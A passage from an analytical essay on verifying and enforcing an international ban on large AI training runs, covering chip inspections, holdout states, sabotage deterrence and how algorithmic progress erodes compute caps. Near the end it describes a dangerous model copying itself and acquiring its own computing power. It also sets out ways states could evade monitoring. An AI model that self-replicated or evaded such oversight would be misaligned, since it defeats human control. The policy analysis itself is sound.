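| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | No | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters compare power use and other signals with the declared work | No | Too imprecise to catch small violations |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Largely | A small, loyal team may keep the secret |
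| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Largely | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | States use spies and intercepted messages | Yes | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

The three methods that rely on people are the closest to ready because they need little new technology. They work best when many people know what a project is doing. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to its Gemini models, not counting many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. A secret project could use fewer people, and Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number further. This suggests that a government should not rely on informants alone, especially to enforce a ban meant to last decades.

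They consider satellite images and searches for hidden sites only supplementary because a determined state could put a data centre underground or disguise it. But that would involve builders and suppliers, any of whom might reveal the site.

### Checking the work without stealing it

The technical layers have to show inspectors what the chips are doing without revealing the developer's weights and code. Those are among the developer's most valuable secrets, and the inspectors may work for a rival state.

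One solution is to repeat a small part of the work. The developer declares each training run and keeps its data, code and regular checkpoints. Inspectors then choose short segments at random, start from the checkpoint before each one, run it again and see whether they get nearly the same result as the developer did. If the developer has falsified 1% of the segments, the chance that 300 random checks find at least one false segment is

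1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

To protect the developer's secrets, the two sides would do this on a separate cluster that both had examined. The inspecting state would supply and guard the chips, and the other state would control everything that left the building. Ideally, that would be little more than a "pass" or "fail". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines a similar scheme that combines a mutually verified data centre with simple monitoring devices in ordinary ones. IAPS's summary of the report, also titled *Verification for International AI Governance*, adds that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, but that verifying others would require major investment.

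Repeating declared work doesn't show that the chips did nothing else. Inspectors would also have to account for the rest of the site's capacity, and small errors matter at this scale. Suppose that a site has 100,000 H100s and the sensors can account for 95% of their work. The other 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips. Over 90 days they could do

5,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.9 × 10^25 operations,

nearly 40 times the limit in MIRI's treaty, though still well short of a frontier run. Again, the methods suit a ban on the largest runs much better than a strict limit. Baker and colleagues designed their system only for projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

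Records kept by the chips themselves could be more precise. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and that software could sign a record of every job the chip runs. Many chips already have some version of secure boot, but Baker and colleagues doubt it would withstand a state that owned the chips and wanted to cheat. They cite a graduate student who broke the security of an Intel component with a laptop in 2020. Manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want to build limits into the hardware, also concede that this technology isn't ready.

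For now, inspectors would have to work on site. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that if inspectors could question staff and examine equipment, hiding a training run would be as hard as getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. This is plausible for a declared data centre, but inspectors would not detect a training run at a site they didn't know about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. If each needed ten resident inspectors, the total would be 5,000, which is manageable.

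If two governments could not agree on any of these methods, they could switch the chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm it. This requires much less trust, because an inspector can check that a rack has no power without learning anything about the models stored there. Barnett describes it as a last resort, since it would also end inference and its economic benefits. Millions of people would lose services they use at work and at home. A government might accept this for a few weeks while inspectors installed their equipment, but the economic losses would be much larger under a long ban. Better verification would reduce those losses by allowing inference to continue, and would also make the ban more reliable.

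### Military sites and secret programmes

All these methods become much weaker when the state itself is cheating. It can order a utility to falsify its records, tell tax inspectors to look elsewhere and imprison people who talk. It might also be able to power a large secret site without the public grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that 100,000 H100s would need about 130 megawatts, and that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts. The state would still have to remove the heat and obtain the chips.

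Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and that they may already keep large numbers in military data centres that they would not open to anyone. Even an honest government would struggle to prove it was complying, because its rivals could not tell a military data centre analysing radar signals from one training a banned model. If each side suspected the other, both might keep secret projects as insurance.

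Baker and colleagues point to nuclear arms control as evidence that rivals can inspect each other. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty in 1991. After it took effect in 1994, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases, submarine ports and bomber airfields, counted the weapons and compared the results with the other side's declarations. Americans also lived near a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and monitored what left its gates. When inspectors counted the warheads on a missile, the hosts could cover them to hide their design.

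The START nuclear arms treaties show that governments will open some of their most sensitive military sites to inspectors if they can limit what the inspectors learn. Letting an inspector count covered warheads is much like running a secret model on a shared cluster and releasing only "pass" or "fail".

START inspectors had an easier job than chip inspectors would. Strategic missiles are large, each side had at most a few thousand, and each had watched the other's bases from space for decades. AI chips fit in the hand, and there are millions of them. START inspectors also didn't have to check what a missile was being used for, but a chip can switch from permitted inference to forbidden training within minutes, so an occasional count would prove very little. Nor did START require either side to prove that it had no spare warheads in storage, which would have been closer to proving that it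 had no secret chips.

The inspections also depended on both governments' continuing consent, and they ended while the technology still worked. Under New START, the successor treaty of 2010, both sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Governments might try to avoid the problem by exempting a fixed number of military chips from inspection. The number would have to be very small, because even 1,000 exempt H100s could pass MIRI's limit in 12 days, though they would need 16 years for a run of 5 × 10^26 operations. An exemption of that size would be tolerable only if dangerous runs had to be very large. It would also be hard to confirm that a closed military site held 1,000 chips rather than 20,000, though inspectors outside the site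 could at least measure its power use and cooling.

### What money can buy and what a rival has to allow

A government could fill many of these gaps within its own borders, without a treaty. It could register every large owner of chips, require manufacturers to report their sales, recruit inspectors and protect whistleblowers. With a few allies, it could track most new chips from the factory. Better sensors, secure chips and shared clusters need research and testing, which would take money and probably several years. Companies would keep selling chips in the meantime, and Barnett thinks that a wide spread of AI hardware might be effectively irreversible.

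However well funded they were, American and Chinese inspectors would need the other government's consent to enter its country's data centres. Without consent, each government could still use satellites, spies and sales records to look for the other's largest sites, but it could seldom be sure what the chips inside were being used for. It would know even less about military sites. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects severe political barriers to verification in sensitive fields such as weapons.

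Research can make it easier for governments to consent to inspections by reducing what inspectors need to see. A government that would never let a rival read its code might accept a sealed power meter or a shared cluster. A treaty could also discourage refusal. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and an AI agreement could adopt the same rule. But a government with no secret AI project might also refuse, to protect other military secrets. Its rival would then have to decide whether to abandon the ban over a site it had not been able to inspect.

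## Dealing with countries that carry on

A government can close data centres at home and, with a few allies, track most new chips, but it has no authority over a country that refuses to stop. If such a country kept training larger models, it would eventually overtake those that had stopped.

### How much time one country's halt buys

Scher and colleagues thought an American pause might gain six months. A year later, that is still a reasonable guess, though estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models range from about two months to a year.

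In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) measured in days how far open-weight models lag. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was level with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The gap was wider in hacking, where Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to the institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

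Both measurements compare publicly available models. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so their lead at the start of a halt would probably be longer. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The choice of test matters too. In late October 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, added harder tasks and more unpublished questions to its index. The Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) notes in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") that the same Kimi model fell from fourth place to twelfth, with 47 points against the leader's 65. Qi thinks the new index revealed weaknesses that older tests had not.

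The gap would equal the time gained only if Chinese developers continued at the same speed after the Americans stopped. Suppose that American companies would need T months to build a dangerous model, that Chinese companies are L months behind, and that a halt in America slows the Chinese to a fraction s of their former speed. The halt then delays the danger by

(L + T) ÷ s − T

If T is 24 months, the delay in months is:

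| Chinese speed after the halt | 3-month gap | 6-month gap | 12-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 75% | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| 50% | 30 | 36 | 48 |

These speeds are invented, but they show that China's dependence on American work could matter more than the exact size of the gap. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make a similar point in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, which separates what Chinese companies achieve with their own chips, researchers and data from what they get from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. If much of their progress comes from the United States, slowing American models might slow AI development worldwide without a treaty, a possibility that *America First* raises.

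Anthropic says that a shortage of computing power holds Chinese companies back, and that they have stayed close to American companies by exploiting gaps in export controls and distilling American models on a large scale. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), however, argues that distillation helps a model start to reason but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Companies that stay within months of the leaders while spending so much less must have very efficient methods, a lot of help from American models, or both.

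An American halt might therefore delay superintelligence by more than six months, but a government could not count on that. Chinese companies could keep distilling whatever American models remained on sale. They could also buy chips that American companies no longer wanted, unless export controls stayed in force.

### Why Anthropic's delay buys only days

A company that delays one training run gains much less time than a country that stops all of them. In November 2026 Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training.) Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for a company whose American rivals are usually within a few months of it. Lifland cites the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous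 capabilities by only two to three days, or one to two hours for each day of waiting.

The effect is so small because research continues while the large run is on hold. Anthropic's researchers can test new methods on smaller runs, with help from its existing models. The large run then starts in January with whatever improvements they have found, which makes up for much of the lost time. Other companies don't have to delay their runs.

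Amodei has also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to develop its successors, which would slow the research itself. Lifland's group projects that, if companies applied the rule to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if it continued throughout. The projections are very uncertain, but they suggest that repeating a short wait with each model can slow progress more than a single long delay to one training run.

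None of this comes close to the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks safety requires. The American lead is far shorter, so he concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

### What a coalition could withhold

MIRI accepts that one reckless project outside an agreement could undo everyone else's restraint. It argues that an agreement could still work if some countries didn't join, because the members would control what such a project needs.

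The members would stop selling AI chips, and the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement. They would also move their own chips to monitored sites so that those countries couldn't rent them over the internet. The chips those countries already had would gradually fail and become obsolete. Members would forbid their citizens to fund, teach or carry out the banned research anywhere in the world. They would also pay former AI developers to do safer work, which would make the developers more expensive to recruit.

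This case is strong when the country holding out has few chips. With 1,000 H100s, it would need at least 16 years to complete a frontier training run. MIRI thinks no outsider could make the most advanced chips if China, the United States and their close allies had all joined. It also expects that a country with little computing power would need many years of algorithm research to offset the coalition's advantage.

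Holdouts could still cause trouble without coming close to superintelligence. Members would have to pay to monitor them, and a member that wanted to cheat could move its secret research to one of them. Companies in holdout countries could undercut competitors that had to obey the rules, which would give firms elsewhere a reason to lobby against joining. A holdout might also race to build superintelligence. If members doubted they could stop it, some might leave the agreement and race as well.

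### When the holdout already has the chips

China's own chip industry is still small. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which China expects to need ten years to catch up in chip production and meanwhile keeps the gap in models to a year or two by smuggling chips and copying American advances. An embargo would make this harder, but it wouldn't remove the chips China already has. If the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025 were a third of China's total, the total was about two million. A tenth of them, running at 40% of full speed, could complete 5 × 10^26 operations in

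5 × 10^26 ÷ (200,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 6.25 × 10^6 seconds, or about 72 days.

Export controls can therefore limit how many such runs China does and how fast it expands, but they can't prevent the next one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) largely agrees that controls have substantially slowed China by raising its costs, though they affect a whole industry more easily than a single training run. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* is more sceptical, because the gap between the best models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening its controls. The gap might have closed faster without the controls, but its narrowing gives little reason to expect an embargo to stop a determined China.

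MIRI accepts that an agreement needs both China and the United States, so its argument for an incomplete coalition applies only to smaller countries that refuse to join. The United States would be even harder to replace than China, because its companies design most AI chips and own a large share of them. If the United States refused to stop, Taiwan could cut off its supply of new chips and the Netherlands its supply of new chipmaking machines, but American companies could keep training AI on the chips they already had.

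Some smaller countries will also have large numbers of chips. In May 2025, OpenAI and several partners announced a data centre in Abu Dhabi that would start with 200 megawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that is enough for about 140,000 H100s, which could complete the same run in a little over 100 days. If the United Arab Emirates seized the site and refused to join an agreement, waiting for the chips to wear out wouldn't help. Even if a tenth of them failed each year, over 80,000 would still work after five years.

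MIRI thinks it is vital that such countries join early, and expects most to do so because they depend on trade with the United States, China or both. This is plausible for the Emirates, which needs American approval for its most advanced chips. But the threat to withhold more chips is strongest before a country has enough for its purposes, so a coalition would do best to get the Emirates' agreement, and put inspectors in its data centres, before the next delivery.

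### From inducements to force

MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty describes responses ranging from sanctions to military action. The table adds the milder measures and shows who would have to agree to each.

| Measure | Who must be willing | Likely effect on a determined holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Inducements | The members who pay, and the holdout's own leaders | Ends the project if the leaders accept |
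| Export controls | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, and China for its own chips | Slows expansion but leaves existing chips |
| Sanctions | The holdout's main trading partners | Raises the cost, usually over years |
| Sabotage | One government with capable hackers or agents | Delays the project |
| Force | A government and its armed forces, often with allies that provide bases | Destroys sites, at the risk of war |

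The main incentive would be access to the coalition's computing power for medicine, science and other permitted uses. Poorer countries would also get technical help, and the coalition would pay part of their monitoring costs. A government that wants AI mainly for its economy might find this a better deal than building its own data centres, but the offer would appeal much less to one that wants military supremacy.

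Sanctions need many willing countries, since the country being sanctioned can trade with whoever ignores them. They also hurt the countries that impose them. In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on most Chinese goods to at least 145% and China answered with 125%, but within about five weeks they had agreed to cut them sharply. Neither government was trying to stop an AI project, and both might endure more if they thought their survival was at stake. But sanctions would have to last for years to wear down a large economy, and a training run takes only months. Severe sanctions also failed to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

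A government needs fewer partners for sabotage or force, so these are easier to start. The draft treaty would allow force only in an emergency or after other measures had failed. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop once the banned work had stopped. An Executive Council would review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

The Council would initially consist of the United States and China, and its decisions would have to be unanimous. That could work well against a third country, because neither power could claim the Council's approval for an attack that the other opposed. But if one of the two broke the agreement, it could block any decision against itself. A state leaving the treaty would also have to give 12 months' notice and help dismantle its ability to build superintelligence, but a superpower that had decided to race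 would have little reason to comply.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that the superpowers could restrain each other without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power avoids attacking because the other could destroy it in return.

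Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state on the verge of superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it can control what it builds. If it loses control, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it could dominate its rivals. They therefore have a strong reason to disable the project first. Large data centres are easy to attack, and building one underground would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A state that understands this should expect to lose its project before finishing it, so it has little reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers are already in this position.

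Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that starts with spying. A rival could then secretly poison the training data or make chips fail more often. The results of training are hard to predict, so the developer might not realise that anyone had interfered. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

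"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, and because neither side could trust the other without verification and the threat of force. The objection applies less to MIRI's proposed treaty, which provides for both verification and force.

#### Could a rival see the project in time?

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the plan assumes. They could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

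Some invented numbers show how serious the second mistake could be. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival really is close to superintelligence. Intelligence agencies would raise the alarm in 90% of such cases, but also in 10% of the cases where the rival is not close. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

About two in three attacks would hit a project that wasn't close to superintelligence.

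Faster AI progress makes the problem worse. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves suggest that AI systems doing AI research could fit ten years of progress into one. At that rate, a spy's month-old report would miss what would otherwise have been ten months of progress.

They expect spying to be fairly easy. An unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies, and companies would need years of extreme effort to keep out a superpower. They also want states to let each other inspect data centres, perhaps with AI inspectors that report only whether a site is building a dangerous model. But a state that admitted such inspectors would already have accepted much of MIRI's treaty.

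#### Where is the red line?

A nuclear attack is obvious when it happens, but AI improves gradually. *Superintelligence Strategy* does not set a numerical limit for a "destabilizing" project. David Abecassis, one of the researchers who drafted MIRI's treaty, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that rivals would have to act on earlier and clearer signs than the start of runaway AI research. Breaking a limit on training runs would be such a sign. The limit would also apply to many harmless projects, but each side would know in advance what the other would treat as a violation.

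Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell each other how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. This would help states respond to a country that carries on, though they would still have to agree on what should trigger a response.

#### Would it stop at sabotage?

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence and warned of escalation. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate if attacked, while MAIM requires it to attack first, over something its rival has not yet built.

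The punishment is also much milder. A country that starts a nuclear war may be destroyed, but one that loses an AI project can try again. If each attempt had a 20% chance of escaping sabotage, the chance that at least one of five would succeed is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

To limit the damage, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities and developing better cyberattacks, so that governments don't have to use missiles. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence is flawed but better than the alternatives. They have a good case against an open race, which could provoke the same attacks without any agreed limits, but a weaker one against a verified treaty, which would give both sides more information and a clearer red line. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff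 to last for decades.

### Preventing, delaying and going to war

A government that attacks a foreign project could stop it or only delay it, and the attack could start a war whether or not it stops the project.

Prevention is most likely to succeed against a small country that depends on imported chips. If the United States and China destroyed its only large data centre and kept up an embargo, it could not replace the hardware. It might still have a copy of the partly trained weights, but too few chips to finish the training. Both powers would have to maintain the embargo for as long as the ban lasted.

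Against China, the same attack would probably cause only a delay. China seems to have had two million chips at the end of 2025, so destroying 100,000 would remove about 5% of them, and the developer could restart from a saved checkpoint at another site. Secret sabotage may cause an even shorter delay. If engineers noticed after a month that hackers had corrupted a training run, they could go back to the last good checkpoint and lose about a month's work. To delay China by years, an attacker would have to hit many sites repeatedly and keep replacement chips out, and China would almost certainly treat that as war.

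Whether a leader should risk this depends on how dangerous the project is. Suppose that the project has a probability r of causing a catastrophe, that a strike has a probability e of preventing it, and that the strike has a probability w of starting a nuclear war. If the war would be as bad as the catastrophe, the strike reduces the total risk only if

r × e > w

A leader who thinks a project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a strike has a 50% chance of preventing it, should not strike if the chance of nuclear war is above 5%. A leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% should accept almost no risk of nuclear war. MIRI would accept a much higher risk, because it thinks superintelligence built with present methods would very probably be catastrophic, and worse than nuclear war. A strike that would only delay the project has a low chance of preventing catastrophe, unless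 the attacker has a plan for using the extra time.

The United States and China together could probably stop most other countries from developing superintelligence, and would rarely need to use force, if both stayed willing and acted before the holdout had many chips. Neither could reliably stop the other. Each could make the other's project slower and more expensive, and could destroy parts of it at the risk of nuclear war, but ending it would require the consent of the government running or protecting it.

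## Keeping a ban effective as methods improve

A ban that stopped every forbidden training run this year might not stop them ten years from now, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI, sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse. The list assumes that governments would use something like MIRI's draft treaty.

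| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production | Owners fooling the monitoring equipment |
| Training limits | Better algorithms; new methods, including longer inference | Training spread over many sites; failed research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can run without people | | |
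| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Most of the reversible problems are political. A government that refuses inspections can later accept them, and a new government can enforce a treaty that its predecessor neglected. But the discovery of a better algorithm can't be undone once researchers around the world know it. If a government could stop development today but is unwilling to, it may therefore have lost the ability by the time it changes its mind.

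These ratings are Barnett's judgments, not measurements. The most pessimistic ones are the easiest to defend because they mostly concern knowledge and computer files, which people can copy almost for free.

### No clear warning

Barnett argues that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody can know before training a model exactly what it will be able to do.

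Even evaluators with inside access, who know much more than a foreign government would, have trouble telling how close AI models are to automating research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators who had seen confidential data agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

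Barnett concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for a clearer signal. This is a good argument for cheap precautions such as tracking chips, which don't commit anyone to a ban. It is a weaker argument for a halt, because without a clear signal a government might halt years before it needed to, or after it was already too late.

### How fast a compute limit wears out

Suppose that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year. The time it takes to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, a factor of 100, is

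log 100 ÷ log r years.

MIRI's treaty forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP and leaves those below 10^22 FLOP unregulated. Suppose the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of r each year. Unless the parties kept lowering both limits, a model that needs just over 10^24 FLOP today could be trained in an unregulated run in about 4.2 years if r is 3, or about 1.1 years if r is 60.

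The threefold estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pretraining. The sixtyfold estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), in which Aaron Scher studied models from 2023 to 2025 and included gains from later stages of training. For each of several scores on Artificial Analysis's index, Scher identified the models that reached it with less computation than any before them, and measured how fast the computation needed fell. The weighted average across the scores was a 57-fold reduction a year, but the median was 16-fold. Scher expected a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

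Ho and colleagues' estimate leaves out post-training, which has become much more important since 2023, so it is probably too low for recent models. Scher's estimate measures catch-up, meaning how little computation a developer needs to match an ability that an earlier model already has. Developers who are catching up can distill the stronger model. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities while using 3% of the computation. The developer of the first superintelligence would have no existing superintelligence to distill, so a limit meant to prevent it should lose effectiveness more slowly than catch-up estimates suggest.

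The sixtyfold figure is also unreliable. The yearly fall ranged from about twofold to almost 30,000-fold depending on the score, partly because one or two unusual models can determine the result. A critic who raised this problem in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* still thought threefold was too low, and predicted that the computation needed to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates between about threefold and fourfold. Epoch AI's Ho now guesses tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. At tenfold a year, the fall from 10^24 to 10^22 takes two years.

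A cap on training might itself slow this progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The important innovations they tested on small models accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that other innovations contributed less than another tenfold. Much of the remainder came from methods that help more as training runs get larger. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

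If developers could not make their runs larger, they would lose many of these gains. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that past measured progress would also have been much slower without growing amounts of computation. A hundredfold gain over 11 years is only about 1.5-fold a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress at a fixed model size and amount of data at about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the fall from 10^24 to 10^22 would stretch to almost ten years.

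This is encouraging for a ban, but a government could not rely on it. The experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the treaty's upper limit. They also didn't test the effect of better training data, which Ho thinks may explain most of the recent progress. People can improve data without large training runs.

### From data centres to single computers

As the computation needed for a dangerous model falls, inspectors have to find smaller groups of chips. Suppose that such a model would take 3 × 10^26 operations today, about as many as the frontier run described earlier, and that each H100 performs 10^15 useful operations per second. Someone who wanted to finish within a year would need this many chips:

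| Years from now | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year | Sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| 1 | 3,200 | 950 | 160 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 95 | 3 |
| 3 | 350 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | 1 | 1 |

As methods improve, inspectors would go from looking for a building with suspiciously large cooling equipment to looking for a single computer. The chips needed would fit under the treaty's cap of 16 unregistered H100s after about six years at the slowest rate of improvement, three years at the middle rate and a year and a half at the fastest. Nobody knows whether 3 × 10^26 operations are enough for a dangerous model. If the true number is a hundred times higher, governments would have four more years at the slowest rate and one more at the fastest.

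Methods could also improve while governments negotiate. If two governments took two years to agree on a treaty and research continued, the computation needed would fall ninefold at the slowest rate and 3,600-fold at the fastest.

### Spreading the work out

A model can be trained on chips spread across several sites. Developers usually keep the chips together because they exchange results at every step of training, which requires very fast connections. In distributed training, each site instead trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites combine their changes only occasionally, so an ordinary internet connection can be enough.

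In 2025 and 2026, small groups used such methods to train models with tens of billions of weights over the internet. Their runs were still hundreds or thousands of times smaller than frontier runs, but the largest were well above the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's treaty would require permission. Barnett notes that both small groups and frontier companies keep publishing better methods.

Eight sites with 16 H100s each could together perform 10^24 operations in three months. None of them would have to register its chips, although any run larger than that would be illegal. Better algorithms make such networks smaller and harder to find. By Parshall's figures, if a tenfold improvement in algorithms let 13 hidden sites do the work of 131, inspectors would need about nine times as many random visits to have the same chance of finding one.

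Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as the number of chips. A common training method takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each could hold a model of about 80 billion weights. A lower limit on memory would force cheats to train smaller models or split one model between sites, which takes much more communication. Governments could also lower the cap on chips, ask internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, or leave the search to intelligence agencies. But a competent adversary might disguise the transfers, and a lower cap would bring more people under inspection.

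Longer inference is a different problem because it can make a model more capable without new training. A "reasoning" model works through many intermediate steps before it answers, and its operator can often improve the answer by letting it work for longer. If this made permitted models dangerous, inspectors would have to check how those models were being used. Barnett regards this as more speculative, and points out that a dangerous ability might require so much inference that only large, monitored sites could run it.

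### A dangerous model that already exists

All these problems get worse once somebody has trained a dangerous model. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly, if it could substantially help to build such a model, or if somebody could modify it to do either. Running a model takes so few chips that governments would have to monitor many more sites.

Deleting the model would not solve this, because nobody can prove that no copy remains, just as with the checkpoints of a halted run. Training also spreads copies of the weights over many chips. Tamper-proof logs would help, but a determined engineer might still recover the weights from physical signals that the hardware gives off, such as changes in its power use, and the developer could do this more easily than an outsider. Inspectors who watch a company erase a disk can't search every other disk in the country,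 so even a government that had deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival.

Released weights are harder still to contain. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to download on a gigabit connection. The authorities could remove the file from public websites and make possession a crime, but they could not reach into every private computer. Suppose that 10,000 people had downloaded the weights, and that each had a 99.9% chance of obeying an order to delete them. The chance that all of them would obey is

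0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.005%

and one surviving copy would be enough to start spreading the model again. Thirteen H100s have enough memory to hold a terabyte of weights, so a group could run such a model without exceeding the treaty's cap.

The worst case would be a dangerous model that could copy itself and obtain its own computing power. Barnett cites RAND research on extreme responses, including shutting down the global internet and using electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions to disable electronics. Even those might fail, because some data centres have shielding.

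Open-weight models were only months behind the best public ones in late 2026. A ban on new training would therefore have to start months before companies built something dangerous, or governments would have to block the release of weights even earlier.

### Restricting research

The obvious remedy is to restrict research so that people don't find better methods. Scher and colleagues included such restrictions in their treaty for this reason, and Barnett thinks a halt lasting more than a few months would probably need some. They would cover work that makes general-purpose AI more capable, and probably work on distributed training too. *Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer as an example of how much one publication can change.

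Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, describes 28 ways to check or support such restrictions. Those that Scher considers most useful depend on who is doing the research:

- To find secret projects, governments would rely mainly on spies and whistleblowers. They could offer whistleblowers money, anonymity, and asylum for their families. America's financial regulator already pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.
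- At companies known to have the skills, AI systems would check code and experiment records and report only suspected violations, so that inspectors would not see everything else.
- At monitored data centres, inspectors would check whether a permitted training run used an algorithm that nobody had declared. A secret laboratory might discover a new method on a few hidden chips, but it would then need a large cluster to get the full benefit.

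Investigators could also interview researchers, search their offices and test new models for unexplained improvements. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for surprise searches. It lets member states demand an inspection of any site in another member state, although none has yet done so. Some of the methods already work in other fields, but others, especially checks on how chips are used, still need a lot of development.

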